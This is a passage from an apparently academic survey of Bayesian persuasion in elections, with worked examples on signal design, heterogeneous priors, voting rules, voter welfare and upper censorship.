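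A sender who seeks votes can't always maximize them in both states with the same signal. If he aims at all three voters, with a likelihood ratio of 4, he gets every vote when the proposal is good and an average of 25 percent when it is bad. If he aims at only two, with a ratio of 7/3, he gets 67 percent when it is good and an average of 29 percent when it is bad. The better choice depends on how likely he thinks each state is. Here, aiming at two gains him so few votes in the bad state that he should do it only if his prior that the proposal is good is below 3/31, or about 0.1. Both senders therefore aim at all three.

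### Sceptics and believers

The sender's prior matters more when some voters already support him. Zhang (2024), in *Persuasion in Networks*, divides receivers into believers, who would say yes without further information, and sceptics, who would say no. In one example, a drug company wants sceptical customers to see the results of a clinical trial, but not believers, because a bad result might put them off.

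Suppose that 60 percent of voters are believers with a prior of 0.6, 40 percent are sceptics with a prior of 0.3, and everyone's threshold is 0.5. Believers support the sender if the message's likelihood ratio is at least 2/3, while sceptics need a ratio of at least 7/3. A cautious sender can use two messages with exactly these ratios, so he always keeps the believers. A bolder sender can use the prosecutor's signal, but its bad news loses him every voter.

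| | Strong message if good | Strong message if bad | Average vote if good | Average vote if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious signal | 7/15 | 1/5 | 79% | 68% |
| bold signal | 1 | 3/7 | 100% | 43% |

A sender with a prior of 0.3 expects 71 percent of the vote from the cautious signal and 60 percent from the bold one. A sender with a prior of 0.6 expects 74 percent from the cautious signal and 77 percent from the bold one, so he risks the bold one. The bold signal gives the higher expected vote once the prior exceeds 33/61, or about 0.54.

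A campaign could avoid this trade-off by sending news only to the sceptics, and might hope to do so through social networks. In Zhang's model, the sender gives a message to a few people, who pass it on if it persuades them. A sender who wants to maximise the expected number of supporters does no better this way than with a public announcement, unless the sceptics are sufficiently better connected than the believers. If people mostly know others who think as they do, the believers hear more of the news, even though the sender wants to reach the sceptics.

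### When disagreement gives the sender something to gain

Alonso and Câmara call a receiver a sceptic if her expectations are less favourable than the sender's, and a believer if they are at least as favourable. The sender may still gain from informing a believer, even though he expects the truth to disappoint her.

In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a new project. The politician can first order a pilot test, and the bureaucrat's effort then equals the benefit she expects the project to bring her agency.

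| Benefit | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The politician expects a benefit of 1.1 and the bureaucrat expects 1.7. Without a test, her effort is 1.7, and he would expect a test that revealed everything to cut it to 1.1. The best test reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, her effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, the benefit must be 1 or 2. She considers 2 five times as likely as 1, so her effort rises to 1.83. The politician gives this second result a probability of 0.9, so he expects an average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat gives it a probability of only 0.6, so she expects the average to stay at 1.7.

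The test works because he gives a higher probability than she does to the result that makes her work harder. When the sender's payoff is a concave function of the receiver's action, every best signal has this property, in that the higher the action a message leads to, the higher the ratio of the sender's probability for that message to the receiver's. The same result can also move their estimates in opposite directions. When the test rules out 1.5, her estimate rises from 1.7 to 1.83 and his falls from 1.1 to 1.06.

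Alonso and Câmara prove that a sender gains from some signal for almost every pair of priors if four conditions hold:

- There are at least three states.
- The receiver's action depends on her beliefs only through her expectation of some quantity, as the bureaucrat's effort does.
- The sender's payoff changes smoothly with that action.
- For almost every prior the receiver might hold, a small change in her action matters to the sender in at least one state.

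A sender can benefit from a test even when its interests conflict with the receiver's. For example, an incumbent who wants a challenger to choose the wrong platform can nearly always find a test that the incumbent expects to make the challenger's choice worse on average. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a lobbyist commissions either a fully revealing study or none. But if lobbyists and politicians start from different beliefs, a partly revealing study is often best for the lobbyist, and Alonso and Câmara suggest this may be why industry-funded studies look biased.

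When the sender just wants a higher action, the exceptions to "almost every" depend on the ratio of the sender's prior to the receiver's in each state. The sender cannot gain if these ratios, plotted against the states' values, all lie on one horizontal or downward-sloping line, and can gain otherwise. The politician's ratios are 8.5, 0.25 and 0.1, which are far from a straight line. If the bureaucrat thought the three benefits equally likely and the politician gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the ratios would be 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which lie on a downward-sloping line. No test could then raise the effort the politician expects, but almost any small change in either prior would make such a test possible. With only two states, the points always lie on a line, and it slopes downward if the receiver is a believer, so the politician cannot gain.

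When there are two possible states, some conflicts of interest leave the sender without a useful signal, whatever the sender's and receiver's prior beliefs. Suppose a receiver sets policy equal to her expectation of a state that is either low or high. The sender wants the policy to be at least the high value when the state is low, and at most the low value when the state is high. Any message that makes the receiver more confident that the state is high also makes the sender more confident of it, so she raises the policy just when he wants it lower.

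The best signal also depends on which tests the politician can use. His test singles out the middle state, which many real tests cannot do. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) covers senders who can use only tests whose better results point consistently towards higher states. It treats the receiver as more optimistic than the sender if the ratio of her prior to his rises with the state. In that case, if the sender's payoff is linear or concave in her expectation, he does best to give her no information. The bureaucrat is more optimistic than the politician in this sense, so with such tests he should give her no information.

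An election with a fixed vote threshold doesn't meet Alonso and Câmara's conditions, because the sender's payoff jumps when the marginal voter changes her mind. If the voters would already pass the proposal, a sender who wants only to win gains nothing from sending a signal, however much his beliefs differ from theirs. Their result applies more naturally to a large electorate in which support rises smoothly with the benefit people expect.

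### Priors that rule out different states

The rescaling formula fails if one person gives probability zero to a state that another thinks possible. A voter who is certain that a proposal is bad puts the odds that it is good at zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise them. If she sees evidence that could arise only from a good proposal, she can't use Bayes' rule to update her belief, because she thought that evidence was impossible.

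Galperti's *Hide or Surprise* (2015) models this by giving the receiver a second prior to fall back on. In his example, a lawyer wants the largest possible refund for a client whose losses are 0, 1, 2 or 3. The lawyer assigns these losses probabilities of 0.35, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1. The judge thinks that only 0 and 2 are possible, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and she orders the refund she believes is most likely to match the loss. If the evidence rules out both 0 and 2, she adopts the lawyer's prior and updates it on that evidence.

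The lawyer can now hide a loss of 1. He designs a message that nearly always means a loss of 1 but has a tiny chance of occurring when the loss is 2. The message makes him almost certain that the loss is 1, but the judge can explain it only by a loss of 2, so she orders a refund of 2. We can still work out her posterior from his, but no longer the reverse, because she would hold the same belief if he were sure that the loss was 2.

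Hiding the losses of 1 and 3 in this way gives the lawyer an expected refund of 1.6, compared with 1.5 if he hides nothing and lets the judge discover that her view of the case was wrong. He does best by combining the two approaches. He sends the same surprising message for every case of a loss of 3 and an equal number of cases of a loss of 1, and the judge responds by ordering a refund of 3. In the remaining cases of a loss of 1, he sends the same message as for a loss of 2. This brings his expected refund as close to 1.8 as he likes.

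### Voters with information of their own

When voters differ only in their priors, the mix of beliefs is the same whether the proposal is good or bad. If they instead differ because each has learned something about the proposal, more of them will favour it when it is good, so no single list of thresholds describes the electorate in both states. These voters also have a reason to learn from each other's opinions, which voters who differ only in their priors do not.

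Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, study a platform that wants policy A to beat policy B in a majority vote. The two policies are equally likely to be the better one, and each voter has her own information, which is right with probability q. Each voter chooses the policy she thinks is more likely to be better, or A if she is undecided, without considering when her vote would be decisive. If q is 0.55 and the platform does not intervene, about 55 percent of a very large electorate vote for the better policy, so it wins.

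The platform commits to a rule and draws a separate message for each voter. Suppose it sends "A is better" to every voter when that is true and to 70 percent of voters when B is better. A voter whose own information favours B, and who starts with a 0.45 probability that A is better, will raise that probability to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.7 × 0.55), or about 0.54, after receiving the message. Everyone who receives the message votes for A, so A wins even when B is better.

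This method stops working when q exceeds 2/3. To persuade voters whose own information favours B, the platform can send the false message to at most a share (1 − q) ÷ q of them, which is then less than half. Another scheme works for slightly higher q. The platform sends messages that are right with probability q, just like the voters' own information. A voter whose information and message conflict is undecided and chooses A, so she votes for B only if both favour it. When B is better, this happens to a share q² of voters, so B loses if q² is at most one half, or q is at most √2/2 (about 0.707). Gradwohl and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can turn the vote against the better policy for any higher q.

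Between 2/3 and 0.707, every rule that works sends wrong messages in favour of B at least as often as wrong messages in favour of A. The platform's messages for A must be strong enough to win over voters who lean towards B, and its messages for B must be weak enough that it doesn't lose the other voters.

Adding uninformed voters can protect the better policy. In the gentler scheme they follow the message, so a share q of them vote for B when B is better, while only q² of the informed voters do. If a quarter of the electorate is uninformed, the limit on the informed voters' accuracy falls from 0.707 to 2/3.

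The limit depends on the messages being independent draws. In a very large electorate they average out, so the platform wins either every time or only when A is better. A broadcaster with one public message can also win some of the time when B is better. If q is 0.75, he can announce that A is better every time it is, and a third of the time when it isn't. After the announcement, voters whose own information favours B are indifferent and vote for A, so A wins a third of the time when B is better. If q is 0.7, the platform does better because it always wins, while the broadcaster wins only 43 percent of the time when B is better.

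More informative sources can make voters easier to manipulate. In *Troll Farms* (2024), the manipulator cannot send informative messages and can only replace some of what voters would have learned with noise. Voters know this may have happened, and what they see can't move them further from their priors than their original sources could have. More informative sources therefore let the manipulator produce a wider range of beliefs, and voters are more likely to be misled into supporting the government. With weak sources, too few voters would move far enough from their priors for the manipulation to work.

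## Several states and shifting majorities

When there are two states and voters agree on which one is good, a single marginal voter decides whether a proposal passes. That can change with three or more states, because voters who agree that one state is good may still disagree about how bad the others are. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara allow any finite number of states. The voters share a prior and see the same message, and the sender wants only for the proposal to pass.

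### One voter and three states

The payoffs below come from an example in Alonso and Câmara's *On-Line Appendix* (2019). They show what three voters gain or lose if a proposal passes, compared with keeping the status quo.

| State | Prior | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mildly bad | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| very bad | 0.7 | −6 | −2 | −3 |

Without further information, all three vote no. Suppose that voter 3 decides alone. Write p(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, δ(ω) for her payoff in that state, and a(ω) for the probability that the sender's signal gives a favourable message there. The sender maximizes

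the sum over all states of a(ω) p(ω),

which is his chance of winning, on condition that every a(ω) is between 0 and 1 and that

the sum over all states of a(ω) p(ω) δ(ω) is at least 0.

The last condition makes the voter willing to vote yes, because this sum has the same sign as her expected payoff after a favourable message. The objective and the conditions are linear in a(ω), so the problem is a linear programme.

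We can solve it by counting. Of 100 such proposals, 20 are good, 10 are mildly bad and 70 are very bad. If all 20 good ones pass, voter 3 gains 20 in total, and the sender can add bad proposals until her losses cancel that gain. Each mildly bad one lowers her total by 0.8, so all ten lower it by 8. The remaining 12 is enough to offset four very bad ones, which lower it by 3 each. The favourable message therefore covers 34 proposals, and the sender wins 34 percent of the time. After the other message, voter 3 is certain that the proposal is very bad.

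Alonso and Câmara prove that every best signal for one voter has a cutoff state, here the very bad one. The proposal always passes in states that the voter likes better than the cutoff, always fails in states that she likes less, and may pass some of the time in the cutoff state itself. The sender adds bad states in order of the voter's loss, smallest first. If he used a different order, he could replace one proposal that gives her a loss of 3 with three that each give her a loss of 1. She would be equally willing to vote yes, and more proposals would pass. The prior determines how many proposals there are of each kind but doesn't affect this order.

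Like the judge in the courtroom example, voter 3 gains nothing, because she is indifferent whenever she votes yes. If the choice were hers, she would want to know only whether the proposal is good, and would pass 20 in 100 proposals.

A sender who also cares about the state uses a slightly different order. Among the states where he and the voter disagree, he starts with those where his gain from passing the proposal is largest relative to her loss. If he ranks the states in the same order as she does but favours the proposal more, and cannot get it passed in every state where he wants it to pass, his best signal is the same as that of a sender who always wants it to pass.

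### The win set

With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each voter's yes region is the part of the triangle on one side of a straight line. Under a k-vote rule, the win set contains every belief at which at least k voters vote yes.

If the rule is unanimity, the win set is the region where all the voters' yes regions overlap. This region is convex, meaning that any average of two beliefs in it also lies in it. If fewer votes are enough, the win set combines the regions won by different coalitions, and an average of two winning beliefs may lose. Alonso and Câmara show this with three voters, A, B and C, and three equally likely states:

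| | state a | state b | state c |
|---|---|---|---|
| voter A | 1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| voter B | −1 | 1.1 | −1 |
| voter C | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |

Each voter votes yes if the probability of her own state is at least 1 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.476. A majority votes yes only if two states each have at least that probability, which leaves less than 0.05 for the third. The win set is three tiny triangles, one around the middle of each side of the large triangle. The prior, which gives each state a probability of 1/3, lies between them and wins no votes.

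The sender can still win every time. He uses three messages, "not a", "not b" and "not c", and in each state he sends one of the two true ones at random. After "not c", states a and b each have probability 1/2. Voters A and B expect to gain 0.05 each and vote yes, while C knows that she will lose 1. Similarly, A and C vote yes after "not b", and B and C vote yes after "not a".

The proposal passes only because the voters have partial information about the state. With no information, they would have rejected it, since each voter gains 1.1 a third of the time and loses 1 otherwise, an average loss of 0.3. They would also have rejected it if they had known the state, because only one of them would then have wanted it.

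This trick works in general. The convex hull of the win set is the smallest convex region containing that set, and every belief in it is an average of winning beliefs. If the voters hold such a belief, the sender can give them one more message that moves them to one of those winning beliefs, and he wins whichever it is. He can therefore plan as if the whole convex hull were winning, although he may need more kinds of message. In the three-voter example, he could not win every time with only two messages.

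Duboscq and de Gournay (2025), in *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion*, solved the same example numerically. Finding the best signal is very hard in large problems, so they made the computation easier by replacing each voter's sharp switch from no to yes with a smooth one. Their program found the three midpoints. When they allowed six messages, three were almost unused, and with nine there were also duplicates.

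A sender needs at most one favourable message for each minimal winning coalition (a group of exactly k voters), plus one unfavourable message. He can merge favourable messages that persuade the same group, just as he can with a single receiver. As with a single receiver, he also never needs more messages than there are states, and in the three-voter example this is the smaller of the two limits.

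Alonso and Câmara also apply the idea to an economic reform that will help one of three equally large sectors and harm the other two. This follows Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991), who studied how uncertainty about who will benefit affects votes on reform. Suppose a worker gains 1 in the winning sector and loses 1 in the others. The sender can name one losing sector, which leaves workers in the other two with even odds of winning. If they break ties in the sender's favour, they vote yes and the reform always passes, even though every worker loses 1/3 on average.

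### Persuading everyone a little, then each majority in turn

The three voters in the first table agree that only the good state is worth a yes vote, and they rank the states in the same order. But voter 1 dislikes the very bad state much more than the mildly bad one, while voter 2 dislikes the two almost equally.

Suppose the sender needs two of their three votes. If he uses the best signal for voter 3, his favourable message covers 20 good, 10 mildly bad and 4 very bad proposals. Over these 34, voter 1 would lose 9 in total and voter 2 would lose 3, so both vote no. He can still pass all 34 by dividing them between two favourable messages:

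| Message | Good | Mildly bad | Very bad | Votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not very bad" | 8 | 10 | 0 | voters 1 and 3 |
| "not mildly bad" | 12 | 0 | 4 | voters 2 and 3 |
| "very bad" | 0 | 0 | 66 | nobody |

He cannot pass more than 34. The losses of voters 1 and 2 average 1 in the mildly bad state and 4 in the very bad one, and voter 3 loses less than that in both. So whenever voters 1 and 2 both want the proposal, voter 3 wants it too, and it can only pass with her support.

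Alonso and Câmara describe this kind of signal as two experiments. The collective experiment separates the proposals that will pass from those that will fail. Its favourable result is good news to everyone but may persuade too few voters. The targeted experiment is run only after a favourable result. Its messages are good news to some voters and bad news to others, but each persuades at least k voters. The sender's chance of winning depends only on the collective experiment.

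Because of this, one voter can stand in for the electorate. A voter is a weak representative voter if letting her decide alone would leave the sender's chance of winning and everyone's expected payoff unchanged. Here, that is voter 3. Alonso and Câmara call her weak because she need not agree with the majority at every belief, whereas an ordinary representative voter would vote yes at exactly the beliefs in the win set.

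The single voter who stands in for the electorate also need not be a member of it. If one yes vote is enough, the sender can aim one message at voter 1, covering 5 good and 10 mildly bad proposals, and another at voter 2, covering 15 good and 7.5 very bad ones. In each message, gains and losses balance for the targeted voter. The sender wins 37.5 percent of the time, as if he faced one voter who lost 0.5 in the mildly bad state and 2 in the very bad one. Each kind of bad proposal goes in the message aimed at the voter who minds it least. Voter 3 votes no after both messages, although she is the easiest of the three to persuade alone.

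Alonso and Câmara prove that a weak representative voter exists for any prior and any k-vote rule if all voters rank the states in the same order. They also show that the sender then does at least as well as he would against the k-th easiest voter alone. He wins 32.5 percent of the time when either voter 1 or voter 2 decides alone and 34 percent of the time when all three vote under a simple majority, so he prefers to face all three. Under unanimity he does exactly as well as he would against the hardest voter alone.

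If voters rank the states differently, the sender may do worse than that. Suppose one voter loses 1 in state x and 4 in state y, another loses 4 in x and 1 in y, and both gain 1 in the good state. The good state has probability 0.2, and x and y each have probability 0.4. The sender can persuade either voter alone 40 percent of the time, by recommending the proposal whenever the state is good and sometimes in the bad state where she loses less. If he needs both votes, recommending it in either bad state makes one of them lose 4, and he wins only 28 percent of the time.

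A best signal therefore produces two kinds of posterior. Some lie in the win set, often with different coalitions approving the proposal. At the others the proposal fails, and these give positive probability only to states in which it would fail if everyone knew the truth, since otherwise the sender could reveal the state and win. When voters agree about which states are good, an unfavourable message leaves at least n − k + 1 of them, enough to block the proposal, certain that they should reject it. When they disagree, different groups may block it in different states, so a message sent in several of these states may not leave any blocking group certain that it should reject the proposal.

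The politician might achieve the same result through an endorser instead of an experiment. He would privately show the state to someone whose policy preferences everyone knows, and that person would tell the voters whatever serves his own interests. The best endorser for persuading two of voters 1, 2 and 3 would support the proposal in the good and mildly bad states and be indifferent in the very bad one. This endorser favours the proposal less than the politician does and more than the voters do. He also has to indicate which coalition should vote for it, so a yes or no is not enough.

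### Who gains and who loses

Free information cannot hurt someone who decides alone, but it can hurt a voter by changing how others vote. Alonso and Câmara compare the sender's best signal with no signal, for electorates that would reject the proposal on their prior beliefs. Under unanimity, no voter loses, because each can veto a proposal she expects to harm her. Under any other k-vote rule, at most k − 1 voters gain.

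To see why, suppose the sender combined all the favourable messages into one. If k voters strictly gained from passing the proposals it covers, he could add a few more bad proposals and those k would still vote yes, so his original signal was not the best one. If his signal already wins every time, there are no more proposals to add, but the combined message then leaves voters with their prior beliefs, under which fewer than k of them want the proposal. So under the best signal, at least n − k + 1 voters gain nothing or lose. With an odd number of voters and simple majority rule, they are a majority.

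If the sender needs more than one favourable message, at least n − k + 1 voters are worse off on average than if the proposal never passed, because a single message combining the favourable ones would fail to win k votes. When the sender persuades two of voters 1, 2 and 3, voter 3 breaks even, and the other two lose 0.09 and 0.03 on average. Voter 1 rightly votes yes to the message that excludes the very bad state, but she loses more when voters 2 and 3 pass the proposal without her after other messages.

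The disagreement among voters can be subtle. In another example, a new road may leave traffic as it was, improve it moderately or improve it greatly. After tax, all three voters lose 0.5 in the first case and gain in the other two. The first voter gains 0.46 from a moderate improvement and 0.53 from a great one, the second gains 0.34 and 0.68, and the third gains 0.23 and 0.85. They have the same income and would agree on whether to build the road if they knew its effect on traffic. The sender still uses one message that persuades the first and third voters and another that persuades the second and third. The first two voters are worse off as a result.

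Adding a rival sender may not help voters. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) adapts the model to an election between two politicians who can each provide information. In its example, competition always leads them to reveal the state completely, which makes a majority of voters worse off than if they had learned nothing. Those voters would do better if only one politician could provide information, because he would choose to reveal nothing.

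Sun and colleagues find that revealing everything is generally not best even for a planner who wants to maximize voters' average welfare. The pivotal voter uses the information in her own interest, which may differ from the average voter's, so the planner can sometimes raise average welfare by withholding some information.

### Which voting rule voters prefer

A rule that requires more votes may block proposals that a voter likes, but it also forces the sender to provide better evidence. For voters 1, 2 and 3, only the second effect matters:

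| Votes required | Chance of passing | Voter 1's payoff | Voter 2's payoff | Voter 3's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.105 |
| 2 | 34% | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 32.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |

All the good and mildly bad proposals pass under every rule. A stricter rule only reduces the number of very bad ones that pass, from 7.5 in 100 to 4 and then 2.5, so every voter prefers it. The same effect explains Alonso and Câmara's result that voters who share a ranking of the states and would vote the same way in each state all prefer unanimity. Each extra vote required makes the weak representative voter harder to persuade, which can raise the cutoff state but never lower it. The cutoff is always a state that everyone considers bad, because the sender would never allow a proposal that everyone considers good to fail.

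Some voters may prefer a voting rule between the extremes when they all rank the states alike but would vote differently if they knew the state. Suppose a road is worth 0, 2 or 4 to each of three voters, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their incomes differ, so they would pay 1.5, 3 and 3.6 in tax.

| Votes required | Chance of passing | Low-income voter's payoff | Middle-income voter's payoff | High-income voter's payoff |
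|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 | −1.2 | −1.68 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.6 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.525 | 0.15 | 0 |

With one vote required, two thirds of the worthless roads pass along with all the others. With two required, the roads that pass are exactly those worth 2 or 4. With three required, only a quarter of the roads worth 2 pass. The low-income voter wants those roads, so she prefers to require two votes.

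Her preferences are single-peaked, meaning that her payoff rises with the number of required votes up to some point and then falls, although it may stay level in places. Alonso and Câmara show that this is true of every voter if they all rank the states in the same order. A voter gains from a higher cutoff as long as it excludes states that are bad for her, and loses once it excludes states that are good for her. If the number of voters is odd and the proposal would not pass on the prior, a majority of voters therefore likes any supermajority rule at least as much as simple majority rule. In the example, the middle-income and high-income voters both prefer unanimity.

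The low-income voter does as well under a simple majority as if she had designed the signal and made the decision herself, because the decision falls to the middle-income voter, who is harder to please. The middle-income voter would reject a road she knew was worth only 2. She accepts it because the sender tells her only that the road is worth 2 or 4, and the average value of 3 just covers her tax. Alonso and Câmara show that any voter has an ideal stand-in like this, who would often reject proposals the voter likes if the sender revealed the truth.

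These results depend on the shared ranking. One counterexample has five voters, a good state with probability 0.2, and two bad states, x and y, with probability 0.4 each. All five voters gain 1 in the good state. Voters 1 and 2 lose 1 in x and 4 in y, voter 3 loses 2 in x and 4 in y, and voters 4 and 5 lose 4 in x and 1 in y.

| Votes required | Chance of passing | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
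|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 28% | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 5 | 27.1% | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

These payoffs follow the pattern of an example that Alonso and Câmara show in a diagram. To get three votes, the sender mixes good proposals with x and persuades voters 1, 2 and 3. To get four, he has to persuade both pairs and can ignore voter 3. Voters 1 to 3, who form a majority, therefore prefer a simple majority to a four-vote rule. Their payoffs fall and then rise (or return to zero) as the rule gets stricter.

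However the voters rank the states, a majority of them still likes unanimity at least as much as a simple majority rule, because unanimity leaves no voter worse off than the status quo, while a simple majority rule leaves most voters no better off. This argument holds only if the proposal would fail on the prior. Otherwise, a majority may prefer a simple majority rule, especially when one voter opposes the proposal in every state and would always veto it under unanimity.

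When priors differ, voters may also disagree about whether unanimity is the best rule, even if they have the same payoffs. Different priors rescale a voter's payoffs, so the sender may include a state that the voter would hate if he thinks it likely and she thinks it very unlikely.

### Voters who know or can learn something themselves

The models so far assume that voters learn only what the sender tells them. But committee members can often investigate for themselves, and a voting rule that encourages the sender to provide information may discourage members from gathering their own. According to *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025), Nicola Persico (2004) found that committees without an outside sender often do badly under rules requiring large majorities, because members have less reason to acquire information.

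Akkar combines the two problems. A lobbyist chooses a public signal about a policy that is either good or bad. Each committee member can then pay for a private investigation before she votes. The best rule lets the most demanding member decide alone. Compared with any other rule, it never makes a good policy less likely to pass, a bad one more likely to pass, or any member spend more on information.

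Suppose that a member would vote yes at any belief of at least 0.5, but finds it worth investigating if her belief is between 0.3 and 0.7. Her investigation would move her belief to 0.3 or 0.7. If her prior is 0.3, a lobbyist can bring her to 0.5 60 percent of the time, but she would then investigate and vote yes in only half of those cases, or 30 percent of the time overall. He does better to bring her to 0.7, which he can do 43 percent of the time, because she then votes yes without investigating. The most demanding member is the one who needs the highest belief to vote yes without investigating. She may be someone who can investigate easily rather than the strongest opponent of the policy.

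The same evidence would stop any other member from investigating under any rule, because a member values information most when she alone decides. The lobbyist can therefore always win at least as often as he would if the most demanding member decided alone. She already passes every good policy, so any further wins must come from bad ones. Akkar's result agrees with Alonso and Câmara's case for unanimity, under which the hardest voter to persuade has the final say. The result assumes that the committee plays the lobbyist's preferred equilibrium. Akkar notes that there may be other equilibria in which members investigate after the same message.

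Voters may also have private reasons for their votes that the sender cannot predict. Alonso and Câmara add a small random shock to each voter's payoff, which she learns after seeing the message. Suppose a lone voter gains 1 from a good proposal and loses 1 from a bad one, apart from a shock that is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. At a belief of 0.5, she votes yes only half of the time, and she is certain to vote yes only at 0.6. At a prior of 0.3, the sender does best by aiming for 0.6, which gives him a 50 percent chance of winning, compared with 60 percent without the shock. The voter gains 0.1 on average, compared with nothing without the shock. Under unanimity, small shocks benefit every voter if adverse ones are common enough, but under a simple majority the sender can still make most voters worse off.

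### Why voters cannot simply demand better evidence

Voters who rank the states alike and agree once they know the truth would not need a stricter voting rule if they could commit to keeping the status quo unless the sender reveals the state. Voters 1, 2 and 3 would each gain 0.2 on average from full disclosure, far more than under unanimity.

The sender can ignore the voters' promise. If he reveals only whether the proposal is very bad, then voters who learn that it is not very bad believe it is good with probability 2/3 and mildly bad with probability 1/3. All three now expect to gain from passing it, and they would give up that gain by keeping their promise. Alonso and Câmara consider the more general case in which the evidence persuades a majority to pass the proposal against the wishes of a minority. The minority could try to enforce a contract, but it would have trouble proving to a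 court that the experiment was not informative enough, which is harder to verify than a vote count.

Voters cannot choose a new rule for each proposal, and a rule that suits one may not suit the next. But they can set different rules for different kinds of decision if they know roughly what the sender will want. Alonso and Câmara give the example of criminal trials, where requiring more votes to convict would push prosecutors to produce more informative evidence if they are usually keener on conviction than jurors are.

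## Voters spread along a continuum of thresholds

A national electorate rarely splits into a few groups whose members all have the same threshold. A more realistic model spreads voters' thresholds along a scale and lets the proposal's quality vary by degrees. Suppose the state ω is the proposal's quality, a number between 0 and 1, and a voter with threshold r gains ω − r if the proposal passes. The voters share the sender's prior and all see the same message. After seeing it, each voter works out the expected quality, m, and votes yes if m is at least r, so thresholds are now measured in expected quality.

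Let G(m) be the share of voters whose thresholds are m or lower. If a message leads everyone to expect a quality of m, a share G(m) votes yes, so the payoff of a sender who wants votes is G(m), the distribution function of the thresholds. This payoff is a smooth curve, steepest where thresholds are most common, rather than a step function with one step for each voter type.

In the main example here, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Thresholds also lie between 0 and 1, but they cluster in the middle. Their density g rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak at 0.5 and falls back to 0 at 1, so that

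G(m) = 2m² for m up to 0.5, and G(m) = 1 − 2(1 − m)² above that.

A sender who reveals nothing leaves every voter expecting a quality of 0.5 and gets half the votes. If he reveals everything, he also gets half on average, because a proposal of quality 0.9 wins as many votes as one of quality 0.1 loses.

In this model, votes depend only on the expected quality. A report that the quality is certainly 0.6 wins the same votes as one that leaves a 60 percent chance that it is 1 and a 40 percent chance that it is 0. The theory relies heavily on this simplification, which *Persuasion and Matching* (2025) describes as the special case in which researchers have made significant progress.

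### Which expected qualities a signal can produce

Since votes depend only on m, we can describe a signal by H, the distribution of expected qualities it produces. If the sender gives several qualities the same message, he replaces them with their average. This makes the distribution less spread out without changing its mean, so H must be a mean-preserving contraction of the prior distribution F. Conversely, by a theorem of Strassen's, every mean-preserving contraction of F comes from some signal. This condition on H plays the same role as Bayes plausibility did for beliefs.

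A signal can produce a candidate H exactly when, for every x, the area under H from 0 to x is no larger than the area under F from 0 to x, and the two areas are equal at x = 1. For example, no signal can produce two equally likely messages with expected qualities of 0.2 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5, as it should be, but up to x = 0.5 the area under H is 0.15 and the area under F is only 0.125. The worst half of all proposals has an average quality of 0.25, so a message sent half the time cannot have an expected quality of 0.2.

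This is why the sender cannot just take the concave closure of G. If quality were either 0 or 1, with equal probability, he could produce expected qualities of 0 and about 0.707 and win 58.6 percent of the vote on average. When quality is spread evenly, he wins less than that, because no group of proposals that occurs with positive probability has an average quality of 0.

### Revealing bad news and pooling good news

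Below the peak at 0.5, the curve G gets steeper, so the sender gains from spreading expected qualities apart. Above the peak it flattens out, and he gains from bringing them together. This suggests upper censorship, a signal that reveals every quality below a cutoff c and sends the same message for every quality above c. After that message, voters expect the average quality above c, denoted m*.

To find the best cutoff, suppose the sender raises it slightly. The proposals at the margin drop out of the shared message, and each loses G(m*) − G(c) in votes. But the shared message becomes more convincing, because m* rises. Each marginal proposal was dragging the pool's average down by m* − c, shared among the whole pool, so removing it brings in g(m*)(m* − c) extra votes in total. At the best cutoff the two effects cancel:

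G(m*) − G(c) = g(m*)(m* − c).

The tangent to G at m* meets the curve again at c. If the tangent at the prior mean is at or above the curve at 0, the best cutoff is 0 and the sender reveals nothing. With the triangular thresholds, this happens whenever the prior mean is at least 0.707.

In the example, m* is (1 + c)/2 and the condition becomes 7c² − 6c + 1 = 0, which gives a cutoff c of about 0.227 and an m* of about 0.613. So 77 percent of proposals get the shared message, and each of them wins 70 percent of the vote. The sender reveals the quality of the rest, which win about 3 percent on average. Across all proposals he averages 55 percent, compared with 50 percent from revealing everything or nothing. Nearly all of the gain comes from pooling the good proposals. If he also gave the bad ones a single message of their own, he would lose only 0.2 percentage points.

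Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) prove in *Censorship as optimal persuasion* that upper censorship is best for every prior exactly when the sender's payoff is S-shaped, meaning convex up to some point and concave after it. A vote-seeking sender's payoff is S-shaped when the density of thresholds has a single peak. The cutoff is below the peak and m* is above it, as in the example.

The proof that no signal of any kind does better than upper censorship uses a second curve, which follows G up to c and then follows the tangent. This curve is never below G, and because it is convex, someone with it as their payoff would want to reveal everything. That person would then get exactly what the sender gets from upper censorship, because a straight line's average over a pool equals its value at the pool's mean, where the tangent touches G. No other signal gives that person more, and no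 signal gives the sender more than it gives that person.

The converse is about payoffs that are not S-shaped, which have a concave stretch somewhere below a convex one. If nearly all proposals have qualities in those two stretches and in the right proportions, the sender does better by pooling the low-quality proposals and revealing the high-quality ones.

The best cutoff falls when voters have lower thresholds. If every threshold in the example dropped by 0.1, the sender would reveal only qualities below about 0.072. A slightly vaguer message would be enough to persuade most voters, so he could include more bad proposals in it.

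### A price test for any signal

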